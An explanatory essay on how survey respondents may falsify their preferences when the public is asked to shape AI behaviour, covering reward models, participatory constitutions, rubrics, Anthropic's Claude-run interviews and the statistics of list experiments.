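# Eliciting public values for AI alignment when respondents may falsify their preferences

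## How public answers shape AI behaviour, and why the answers may be false

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people want them to. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens late in development, after the model has learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to give some kinds of response more often than others. Their own staff and paid raters have made most of the choices about which kinds to favour, but some companies and research groups now also ask members of the public how a model should handle a disputed subject, what rules it should follow, or which of two responses is better.

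Opinion researchers have long known that people answer some questions falsely. The economist Timur Kuran called one form of this "preference falsification", in which people misstate their preferences because of the social or political consequences they expect. A person's private preference is what they would choose or say if nobody could reward or punish the answer. Their stated preference is what they tell a survey, an interviewer or a group, and it is the only one a training method can use.

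### From an answer to a model's behaviour

Public answers most commonly shape AI behaviour through comparisons. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. People see a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer, and each choice becomes a preference label. Developers then fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives responses numerical scores, so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that such reward models have learned from millions of human judgments. A newer variant adjusts the language model directly from the labels, without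 a separate reward model, but has the same problem with false labels. Both methods assume, as Conitzer and colleagues state, that people's choices reflect a true underlying reward, with some noise.

People can also supply rules. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise responses. A model also uses the principles to judge which of two responses is better, and those judgments train the reward model. The principles can come from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) built its list from statements that American adults had proposed and voted on. OpenAI has also used answers from a crowd to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. When principles are chosen by vote, false votes do damage if they change which principles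 make the cut-off. A principle that just misses it has no influence on the model, however many people privately wanted it.

Rubrics fall between the two. A rubric is a checklist for a good response. In the usual scoring method, described in *ExecRubrics* (2026), a judge model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of the criteria met divided by the total positive points. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, drew such rubrics from a crowd so that others could inspect why people preferred a response as well as which one they preferred. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a rubric's wording and format can change the scores, which adds another source of error.

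The fourth route uses existing survey answers. The World Values Survey has asked people in about a hundred countries about religion, politics and family life, and researchers can train a model to reproduce their answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) fine-tunes seven models to match each country's distribution of answers, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) does similar work on groups within the United States. If people falsified their answers in the original interviews, such a model learns those answers as if they were the country's real views.

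### Kuran's account of private and public preferences

Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise everyone, including the revolutionaries. His answer, in Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, is that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak. He defines the private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Call it *x*, and call the position the person takes in public *y*. The person chooses *y* to make this sum as large as possible:

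$$V(y \mid x) = R(y) + N(y \mid x)$$

*R* is the value of the reputation that comes with declaring *y*, including the friends, favours and safety it brings. *N* is the value of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The sum does not include which government ends up ruling, because one person among millions has almost no effect on that.

Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, adds back people's interest in the outcome. Rasmusen's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* illustrates this with a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a person wants the result to be 30 and feels truest to themselves saying 30, but the people around them reward saying 70. They will say 30 if they care little about reputation, and 70 if they see no chance of affecting the result and do not much mind speaking falsely. Most people give an answer in between.

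The integrity term separates Kuran's theory from one of pure opportunism. An earlier model by Gordon Tullock left it out, and so implied that people change sides as soon as the other side offers more. Kuran responds with the example of Iran in 1978–79. Many of the Shah's supporters went over to Khomeini as the Shah weakened, but not all at once, and some held out at great risk to themselves after he had fallen.

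False answers spread because *R* depends on what everyone else says. A larger camp can offer its members more company and protection, so each person has a threshold at which changing sides becomes worthwhile. In Rasmusen's example, a person whose private position is 20 publicly backs 0 when the average position of everyone else is 59, but backs 100 when that average reaches 60. That switch raises the average facing the next person, who may then switch too. In one of Kuran's hypothetical societies, public support for the opposition is stable at either 0% or 100%. It falls to 0% if people expect it to be below 20% and rises to 100% if they expect it to be above 20%, even though private preferences are the same in both cases. In another of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition in private, but none of them says so publicly.

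If this is right, the same respondents could give a developer quite different answers depending on what they believe others think. But people also follow others because they trust them, as when the party in Rasmusen's Korean restaurant example lets one person choose the dishes. Such followers have changed their private preferences and state the new ones truthfully, so not every bandwagon is falsification.

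Researchers also can't avoid the problem by watching what people do. Kuran (1990) observes in *Private and Public Preferences* that a man who joins a riot may want a new government, or may simply think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines. Similarly, a person who clicks on a response while someone is watching may not actually prefer it.

### Who the respondent has in mind

Kuran's theory concerns declarations that other people hear about, and an answer given alone to a survey may or may not be one. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) offers a way to tell. Sensitivity bias is the share of people who state a view when asked directly minus the share who hold it, where the gap arises because the question is sensitive. In this account, the bias occurs only when respondents have some person or group in mind (possibly themselves), believe that this person or group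 can learn or guess their answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some bad consequence from giving a different one.

Two of the three sources of false answers below fit that description. Strategic misreporting does not, because it needs nobody to be afraid of.

| Source of the false answer | Whom the respondent has in mind | Direction of the error | Would anonymity remove it? |
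|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability bias | Interviewer, family, peers, or the respondent's own self-image | Towards the respectable answer | Only the part that concerns other people |
| Fear of the state | Officials, police, anyone who can punish | Towards the answer the government wants, or into silence | Yes, if respondents believe in it |
| Strategic misreporting | Whoever will act on the result | Whichever way pulls the result towards the private preference | No |

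The best evidence on social desirability comes from questions whose answers researchers can check against records. Early American election studies overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, because people who had stayed at home said they had voted. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) collects studies that match each person's answers to their records, and far more of the errors make respondents look better than worse. In a study of business taxes in Uganda, 85% of the evaders denied evading. People who have paid their taxes rarely say they evaded them. But no record exists of what a person privately thinks a chatbot should say about abortion, so the size of the error on such questions is much harder to know than its likely direction.

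People in different groups can even misreport their views in opposite directions. Blair and colleagues note that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. A pooled survey can therefore show little overall bias because the groups' errors offset each other.

Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, distinguish between giving the respectable answer and giving the safe one, as people do under a repressive government. Some people voice support they do not feel, while others censor themselves by skipping the question or answering "don't know". Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments, in which respondents report only how many items on a list they agree with. Across 21 studies where researchers expected people to overstate their support for an authoritarian regime, direct questions produced on average 14.2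 points more support than list experiments did. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* confirms this figure.

A promise of anonymity helps these respondents only if they believe it, and they may have good reason to doubt it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that the apparently anonymous worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, could expose personal information, and that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out 87% of Americans. AI researchers have recruited raters on Mechanical Turk. These raters are more likely to worry about future work than about the police, but in both cases the fear is that someone with power over them might see the answer and dislike it.

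People may also misreport their views strategically, to change the result. Suppose a developer averages ten people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other nine average 50. A person who wants 30 and says so brings the average to 48. By saying 0, the same person brings it to 45. Rasmusen argues that people may exaggerate or conceal how extreme they are to move a decision, and that this sometimes harms their reputation. Kuran left this motive out in 1989, which is reasonable for a nation of millions but less so for a panel of a thousand or an organised group that answers together. Huang and colleagues told their participants that the answers would become rules for training a chatbot, so the participants knew they could influence it. Keeping answers secret does not remove this motive, and voting theorists have proved that under a very broad class of rules for combining answers, people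 can sometimes gain by misreporting.

### A majority that changes sides

Falsification can reverse the majority preference in training data. Suppose 60% of people privately prefer response A to response B, but 30% of those people say B because it is the respectable or safe choice. Everyone who prefers B says so. The reported share for A is then 42%, which is 18 points (60% × 30%) below the true share.

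Many reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, into the probability that a person picks A:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Fitting the model to the labels means solving this for the gap. If *p* is the share of labels that favour A, then *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub> = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Truthful labels would give ln(0.60/0.40) = +0.41. The labels people supplied give ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32, so the reward model scores B above A. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards the response that most people privately like less.

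Training can also greatly magnify the error. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β that keeps the model close to its starting point. Under the standard form of that penalty, training to the optimum would multiply the model's starting odds of giving A rather than B by *e* raised to the power (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β. With β at 0.1, a common setting, truthful labels would multiply those odds by about 58, while the false labels would divide them by about 25. The method is designed to reach that optimum, but real training rarely does.

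Eighteen points is a large bias, since Blair and colleagues found that sensitivity biases are typically smaller than 10 points and close to zero on some subjects. But a much smaller bias can erase a narrower majority. A 60–40 majority disappears with a bias of 10 points, which requires only one in six of A's supporters to answer falsely, and a 55–45 majority disappears with a bias of 5 points, which requires one in eleven.

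Asking more people reduces sampling error but does not reduce the 18-point gap. With 100 respondents, the reported share for A would usually fall between 32% and 52%, and about one survey in twenty would show a majority for A by chance. With 1,000, the range is 39% to 45%. With 100,000, it is 41.7% to 42.3%, and the developer can be practically certain of the wrong answer.

Testing on new answers would not reveal the error either. Hitzig and colleagues found that scores from their rubrics predicted human rankings that had not been used to produce those scores. This is decent evidence that the rubrics capture people's stated preferences. But if people falsified the new rankings in the same way, a rubric that reflects the falsification will predict those rankings better than one that doesn't.

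Inattention and unrepresentative sampling affect the same 60% differently from falsification. If everyone is honest but 30% of respondents click at random because they are not paying attention, A's reported share falls to 57% and the reward gap to +0.28, a weaker signal that still favours A. An unrepresentative sample gives truthful answers from the wrong mix of people, which developers can partly correct by recruiting differently or weighting the answers. Neither correction fixes falsification, because even a perfectly representative sample would still report 42%.

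Blair and colleagues say that sensitivity bias presupposes that each respondent has a definite view to conceal, but many people have never considered how a chatbot should behave. Guaranteeing secrecy cannot reveal a preference that they do not have. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI after pilots without the screen produced data problems.

Real datasets don't record why respondents answered as they did. Baik and Shen warn that a respondent who gives inconsistent answers may be falsifying some of them, may be inattentive, or may simply hold mixed views. Consistent answers may also be false, if the respondent hides the same opinion every time.

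## What AI developers have asked the public, and how they guarded against false answers

AI developers have published a good deal about whom they asked and what they asked, but much less about whether people answered honestly. Researchers in only one of the projects below compared people's answers with records of what people do, and the two did not match.

### Two early datasets

Collective Constitutional AI gathered its public principles in 2023 from about 1,000 American adults. They used Polis, an online tool that shows one statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass. The researchers favoured statements that had support across different groups of voters. Participants did not have to defend their votes to a stranger, and they could pass if they did not want to commit. But the data do not distinguish people who passed out of caution from people who had no opinion.

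Anthropic later used one principle from this exercise in the constitution for its Claude 3 models: the model should be accessible to people with disabilities. Most people probably want that, but few would vote against it even if they didn't, so the votes can't show how many had private doubts.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found no participatory constitution that had consulted people other than US citizens. They reanalysed PRISM, a 2024 dataset covering 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, including census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. Participants wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave, with no list of options to steer them. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness, with some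 wanting sources, some expert opinion, and some a model that would voice unpopular views.

An open question like this lets people answer in their own words, but they give whatever comes to mind first. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. If someone left out a value, they may have hidden it, forgotten it or never held it.

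PRISM allows a partial check on false answers. Its participants also talked with live models and scored the responses, so a researcher can see whether people who asked for unpopular views gave high scores to responses that expressed them. But participants knew that researchers would see both their survey answers and their conversations, so anyone who hid a view in the survey had reason to hide it in the conversations too.

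### OpenAI's rankings and rubrics

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge responses rather than write principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where good behaviour is a matter of opinion. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices in writing. They also scored some ready-made criteria and could add their own.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses as the Model Spec would require. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, with high agreement on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

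People often have reasons to hide what they think about those subjects. A person who privately wants a chatbot to write erotica, but ranks the refusal first because it looks respectable, counts as agreeing with the Spec, which makes agreement look higher than it is. The gaps suggest that many participants stated preferences that differ from the Spec, but they can't show how many others hid such preferences. The ranking model could also inflate the figure. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interprets the Spec. If those preferences leaned towards the respectable answer, the model's rankings would be biased in the same direction as the participants'.

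Participants lived in 19 countries but came originally from more than 50, a difference that matters when studying fear of the state. OpenAI appears to list China, Russia, Iran, Syria and Venezuela among the less common countries of origin. It also appears to name 18 of the 19 countries where participants lived, and none of those five is among them. About a third of participants lived in the United States. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, classes a few of the other countries of residence, such as India, Kenya and Malaysia, as only partly free.

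A Russian living in Germany can usually answer more freely than one living in Moscow, although some emigrants worry about relatives at home. Participants also had to read English. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how people answer under a repressive government. Models trained on the World Values Survey, by contrast, do use data from interviews held inside such states.

OpenAI lists eight limitations, including the small sample and the ranking model's interpretation of the Spec, but none concerns whether participants answered honestly. OpenAI also does not describe what it promised them about anonymity. Its staff decided which proposed changes to adopt, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks such as mass political persuasion. This probably gave participants less reason to misreport strategically, because they could not count on exaggeration to change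 the Spec.

Exaggeration could have more effect in CoVal, the set of rubrics that Hitzig and colleagues built from the same study. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. In the fuller version of the rubrics, a criterion with mean rating *r̄* from *n* people has this weight before the score is normalised:

$$w = \bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so each written-in criterion was rated only by its author. If the author gave it a 10, its weight is 10. About 17 people worked on each prompt, and a ready-made criterion that all 17 rated at an average of 5 has a weight of 5 × 17<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 10.2. One insistent person could thus count for nearly as much as 17 mildly favourable ones. The shorter version keeps up to four criteria per prompt with the highest average ratings, which again favours a criterion whose only rater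 gave it a 10, although researchers first merged similar criteria and reviewed the results. Nothing suggests that participants knew how the scoring worked, but a group that did know could exploit it.

Hitzig and colleagues then ran a validation study in which 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. 685 had taken part before and 297 were new, from 31 countries. The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. The result held for the new participants, so the rubrics reflect more than the preferences of the people who wrote them. The study could not establish why individual raters went against the score in nearly 40% of comparisons.

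### Anthropic's interviews, conducted by Claude

Anthropic has used Claude to interview people, starting with 1,250 professionals from crowdworker platforms (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic, 2025). Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation (working on a task with them) and 35% as automation (doing the task for them). Anthropic's records of Claude conversations showed a much more even split, with 47% of tasks involving augmentation and 49% automation.

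The comparison is loose because it sets a share of people against a share of tasks, and the two datasets cover different people. Anthropic also notes that users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make their conversations look more automated than their work is. Still, it names social desirability bias as a possible cause and lists it among the study's limitations, along with participants' knowledge that an AI was interviewing them about AI.

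The pilot produced some evidence that people will tell the interviewer things they hide elsewhere. In the general workforce sample, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker, who had agreed that Anthropic could publish the transcript, told Claude about keeping quiet when a colleague announced that they hated AI.

In December 2025, Anthropic opened the interview to Claude users in general for a week. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) covers interviews with 80,508 of them, in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked what they had last used a chatbot for, what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It then asked how AI might develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Claude-based classifiers sorted the answers into categories.

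Anthropic promised confidentiality, which is weaker than anonymity. It told people beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details, and it removed those details before its researchers analysed the interviews. But people took part through their own Claude accounts. Under its terms for the December sessions, Anthropic can keep interviews for up to five years, and its Trust and Safety team may read any that its systems flag for breaking the usage policy. A respondent who fears that a government could obtain the records has as much reason for caution as in any survey that stores names. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share responses with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what participants choose, and may combine them with summaries of how people use Claude.

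The published percentages leave out many of the people who said least. *Compacting*, an essay on the study, reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 of the interviews, or 29%, as spam, unserious or extremely minimal. Most of these people were probably careless, but people who are afraid may also give very short answers. According to *What do you want from AI?*, another essay on the study, 97.6% of respondents gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. In at least part of its analysis, Anthropic dropped people who did not answer the question about concerns, which would exclude anyone who skipped it out of caution.

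One participant posted a transcript online, titled *what the ai*. Claude first asks the person not to share anything private, such as health details. It then responds to most answers with approval, calling one "a really thoughtful distinction", and offers its own summary, which the participant accepts with "basically, yeah". Survey organisations train human interviewers to react neutrally to answers. Approval may help people open up, but some will find it easier to accept a neat summary than to correct it.

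However, respondents also raised concerns that didn't flatter their host. They worried about AI being unreliable in 26.7% of interviews, about it being too restricted in 11.7%, and about it agreeing with users too readily in 10.8%.

### Why so few East Asian users mentioned surveillance

One regional difference in these interviews looks like self-censorship. Users raised concerns about surveillance and privacy in 13.1% of all interviews and 17% of those in Western Europe, but in only 7% of those in East Asia. About 10,000 East Asian users took part, so chance could have shifted the 7% figure by no more than about half a percentage point.

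Fear of the state is probably not the main reason East Asia's figure was the lowest of any region. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so most of the East Asian respondents probably live in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, where people can criticise surveillance safely. If fear were the main reason, the figures would probably be even lower in Central Asia and the Middle East, where more governments punish criticism. I would not rely too heavily on that comparison, since those regions supplied few respondents and the Middle Eastern group probably includes many Israelis.

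East Asian users may really care less about surveillance, or care more about something else. They raised cognitive atrophy (18%) and loss of meaning (13%) somewhat more often than respondents overall. Anthropic found that people voiced only 2.3 concerns on average, so someone with a pressing worry can leave a milder one unmentioned. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, warns that open-ended answers capture only what people happen to mention. So although 7% raised surveillance unprompted, the share who would say they worry about it if asked could be much larger.

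Claude asked the questions in the same order everywhere, so the order alone can't explain a regional difference. But Claude asked what would run contrary to each person's own vision, and the visions differed between regions. East Asia had the highest shares of people who wanted personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%). Someone who has just described becoming a better person may think next about losing the ability to reason rather than about cameras in the street.

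The sample may affect the figures too, because everyone interviewed already used Claude, and people who distrust what companies or governments do with their data may never have opened an account. If such people avoid American chatbots more often in Japan than in Germany, the Japanese figure will be lower even if everyone answers truthfully. Claude's classifiers might also miss indirect complaints in Japanese or Korean that they would detect in English.

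Researchers could separate these explanations fairly cheaply:

- Figures for each country would show whether the low share comes from places where people have something to fear.
- If Claude asked a random half of users about their concerns first, without mentioning their hopes, the difference between the halves would measure the effect of the order.
- A direct question to a general sample would show how many people worry about surveillance without bringing it up, and whether non-users worry more.
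- Human coders who speak the languages could check the classifiers.
- A list experiment alongside the direct question would test for caution, since a much higher figure from the list would mean that some people were hiding the worry.

Real indifference would become the best explanation if the gap survived all of this.

### Do people tell a machine more?

Anthropic's researchers did not expect people to be so candid. In a passage from the study's appendix, quoted in *Compacting*, they report hearing about grief, mental health crises and money trouble that their human interviewers rarely encounter. They suggest that people risk little socially by being vulnerable when the listener isn't a person. But they had no comparison group of people talking to human interviewers, and a reader commenting on *What do you want from AI?*, who has run large surveys inside products, describes getting intensely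 personal answers from simple open questions without AI.

Experiments give the idea some support. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They led some participants to believe that software controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software reported being less afraid to disclose things and trying less to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

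Respondents who disclose more do not always answer more accurately. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) could measure both disclosure and accuracy in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* because they asked university graduates about matters in the university's own records, such as poor grades. They randomly assigned the graduates to a human interviewer on the telephone, an automated telephone voice or a web form. Graduates using the web form admitted more and answered more accurately than those talking to a human interviewer. Results for the automated voice fell in between. A machine that talks may therefore lose some of the benefit of a plain form, though an automated telephone voice from 2008 is a poor proxy for Claude.

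Both experiments concern embarrassment in front of a listener. Someone who is afraid of the police or an employer cares who can read the transcript later, and replacing the human interviewer with Claude doesn't change who can read it. In Anthropic's pilot, 97% of participants felt that the interview had captured their thoughts well, but this doesn't show that they answered candidly, because a person can give a guarded answer and still be pleased with the conversation.

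### Surveys beyond one company's users

For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025. The sample included people who don't use AI. Respondents rated how much each of 20 listed harms worried them. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency 56% and misinformation 52%. In the Claude interviews, where people had to think of their own concerns, 22.3% raised jobs and the economy, 16.3% cognitive atrophy and 13.6% misinformation. The figures aren't directly comparable because both the respondents and the questions differed. Still, gaps this wide suggest that an open question misses many worries that people would report if shown a list.

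A sample of AI users can also misrepresent the public even when everyone answers honestly. In the survey, 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all.

Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which covers sampling error but not sensitivity bias. In the limitations section, it says only that the survey captures what Americans believed in late 2025, and does not mention false answers. Anthropic did treat silence more carefully here than in the interviews. It kept people who skipped a question or answered "don't know" in most of its totals, so it did not have to assume there that they agreed with everyone else. Respondents seem to have felt free to criticise the industry, since only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology develops. Anthropic does not say whether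 they knew that an AI company had paid for the survey.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that had worked with Anthropic on Collective Constitutional AI, now runs international surveys called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* counts six rounds in 2025, with over 10,000 participants across more than 70 countries. Banks (2025) explains in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* that Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, sets a quota for each world region in proportion to its population. Where Prolific has many members, it balances the sample by country and sex. In regions where participants are harder to reach, people from any country can join until the places run out.

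Respondents from the freer or better-connected countries in a region can fill its quota. Banks does not list the countries, so readers can't tell from the total of more than 70 how many respondents lived under an authoritarian government.

Participants spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online platform where they write answers in one of seven languages and vote on other people's answers. Software ranks the answers by how widely participants agree with them. This gives each respondent another audience to think about besides the organisers. Some may copy what looks popular, but others may discover that people share a view they thought only they held, which in Kuran's theory makes it easier to speak. Meta's community forums expose participants to each other more directly by having them discuss the questions in groups.

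Some of the questions would be risky to answer honestly in some countries. For example, across the 2025 rounds, 58% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Where people can get into trouble for criticising officials, some who agree may not say so, which would make the true share higher.

Participants may also have a reason to answer strategically. The Collective Intelligence Project's launch announcement, *Global Dialogues*, invites AI companies and governments to commit to taking the results into account. The organisation reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have since used them. Banks mentions data-quality checks, but neither Banks nor the organisation's two accounts explain what participants are told about anonymity or how anyone would detect a false answer.

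The table sets the projects' most relevant safeguards beside the problems that remain.

| Project | Who answered, and how | Most relevant safeguard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults; votes on statements | Voters can pass | Caution and lack of opinion look the same |
| PRISM | 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, 75 countries; open answers and scores for live responses | Researchers can compare answers with scores | Participants know that researchers see both |
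| Collective alignment and CoVal | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries; rankings and criteria | Second study with 297 newcomers | Newcomers may falsify in the same way |
| Claude interviews, pilot | 1,250 professionals; conversation with Claude | Comparison with records of Claude use | The records describe different people |
| Claude interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 Claude users, 159 countries; conversation with Claude | Removal of identifying details before analysis | Interviews pass through personal accounts; very short ones drop out |
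| Public Record | 51,993 Americans; closed questions | "Don't know" answers stay in most totals | No test for false answers |
| Global Dialogues | Over 10,000 people, more than 70 countries; written answers and votes | Regional quotas and data-quality checks | Unknown number living under authoritarian governments |

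## List experiments: how they work and when they fail

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive view without revealing which of them hold it. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in 1984, and researchers have since used it to ask about drug use, racial prejudice, vote buying and support for dictators. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies it to language models. The AI developers described above asked people directly, so a list experiment is an obvious way to check whether those people answered honestly.

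### Counting statements instead of picking them

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a country's adults think an AI assistant should help users criticise their government. Software divides the respondents at random into two equal groups. The first group sees four statements, which say that an AI assistant should:

- translate personal letters
- show paid advertisements in its answers
- keep its answers short, even if it leaves out details
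- explain its reasoning in full, even if the answer becomes long

One group of respondents sees four statements. A second group sees the same four and a fifth, that an AI assistant should help users criticise their government. Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If someone in the second group reports "three", nobody who reads the answer can tell whether they agreed with the fifth statement.

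The researcher then subtracts one group's average count from the other's:

$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{short}}$$

If the short list averages 2.00 and the long list 2.65, the estimate is that 65% agree with the fifth statement. This holds under three assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** The two groups would have given the same average count if both had seen the short list.
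- **No design effects.** The fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four.
- **No liars.** People include the fifth statement in their count if they agree with it, and leave it out if they don't.

### Why a list needs so many respondents

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the counts in each have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error of the estimate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{1000}+\frac{0.9^2}{1000}} = 0.040$$

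which gives a 95% margin of 7.9 percentage points either way. A direct question to all 2,000 people would have a margin of only 2.1 points. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample, the list would need about 14 times as many respondents, or 28,000, to match it. Blair and colleagues arrive at the same ratio using average values from real list experiments. Half the sample never sees the sensitive statement, and everyone's opinions about letters and advertisements add noise.

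In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, two groups saw different fifth statements. The counts Blair and colleagues report imply that 20% had received money from a party or politician, and that 23% had voted for one because of such money. The second figure should not be higher, because everyone in that category should also be in the first. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance alone can explain the contradiction.

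A list experiment with about 1,000 people, the size of OpenAI's collective alignment study, would have a margin of error of 11 points. If those people were spread evenly over the study's 19 countries, the margin for each country would be nearly 50 points, and an estimate of 65% could mean anything from 17% to 100%. Comparisons between groups are difficult even in larger samples. According to Blair and colleagues, a study of 2,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 points. The Claude interviews are a rare case where the sample is large enough. With about 10,000 East Asian users, a list experiment on surveillance would have a margin of 3.5 points.

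### How the counts go wrong

A person who agrees with all five statements gets no protection, because answering "five" reveals agreement with each one. If they are afraid, they may say "four", which lowers the estimate. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. A floor effect arises when disagreeing is dangerous. For example, if the fifth statement praised the government, answering "zero" would reveal that the person disagreed with it.

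Blair and colleagues point out that a list also does nothing about answers that people falsify to protect their self-image, because it can't hide an answer from the respondent. And an interviewer can undo a list's protection by letting someone go through the statements aloud.

The fifth statement may also change people's answers to the other four. Blair and colleagues note in their supplement that respondents may lower their count to make clear that they reject the sensitive statement. If one person in ten in the long-list group leaves out one harmless statement for this reason, the estimate falls by 10 percentage points. People may also count differently because the list is longer, or because they judge each statement against the others.

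Careless answers cause errors even when nobody has anything to hide. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, considers people who pick a number at random. They average 2.0 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so the difference between the groups is 0.5 whatever these people think. If a share λ of respondents answer this way and the true share is π, the list will on average give

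$$(1-\lambda)\,\pi + 0.5\,\lambda$$

If 14% of respondents answer at random, a true share of 65% becomes an estimate of 63%, which hardly matters, but a true share of 5% becomes 11%. The error is even larger if careless respondents always pick the highest number.

Some of these problems produce contradictory results that researchers can check for. Anyone who agrees with all five statements also agrees with the four harmless ones, so "five" should be no more common in the long-list group than "four" is in the short-list group, apart from chance. Blair and Imai's *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (2012) provides a test for this. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes another test for researchers who also ask the sensitive question directly. Among people who openly agree with the sensitive statement, the average count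 should be 1 higher in the long-list group than in the short-list group.

Those people weren't hiding anything, though. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains that no statistical check can establish whether the others counted truthfully, because nobody knows their true answers.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose the harmless statements well. Nearly everyone will accept translating letters and few will accept advertisements, which keeps most counts away from zero and five. Short answers conflict with full explanations, so most people will agree with one of the two, which keeps the counts close together and reduces the noise. But if everyone agreed with exactly two of the four harmless statements, anyone who reported "three" from the long list would reveal that they agree with the sensitive one.

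In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements. The sensitive statement appears on the first list for half the respondents and on the second for the rest, so everyone sees it once. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used this design with paid online participants. Each list had three harmless statements, such as one about whether the person's previous study had asked about politics. Participants had to complete a practice count correctly before starting, which should reduce mistakes.

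Researchers can also combine a list with a direct question. If 50% of people agree openly, and the list suggests that 30% of the others agree privately, the total is 50% + (30% × 50%) = 65%. This estimate assumes that nobody falsely claims to hold the view. The method also requires asking the question that people may be afraid to answer.

Blair and colleagues collected estimates of how much each method reduces the variance, the square of the standard error:

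| Remedy | Reduction in variance | Limitation for questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen harmless statements | 40–55% | Counts that are too similar reveal answers |
| Double list | About 50% | Respondents must do the counting task twice |
| List combined with a direct question | 12–50% | The direct question can expose people |
| Known totals, such as official vote counts | 88% in one study | No official count of views on chatbots exists |

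A double list thus needs about seven times as many respondents as a direct question, rather than 14.

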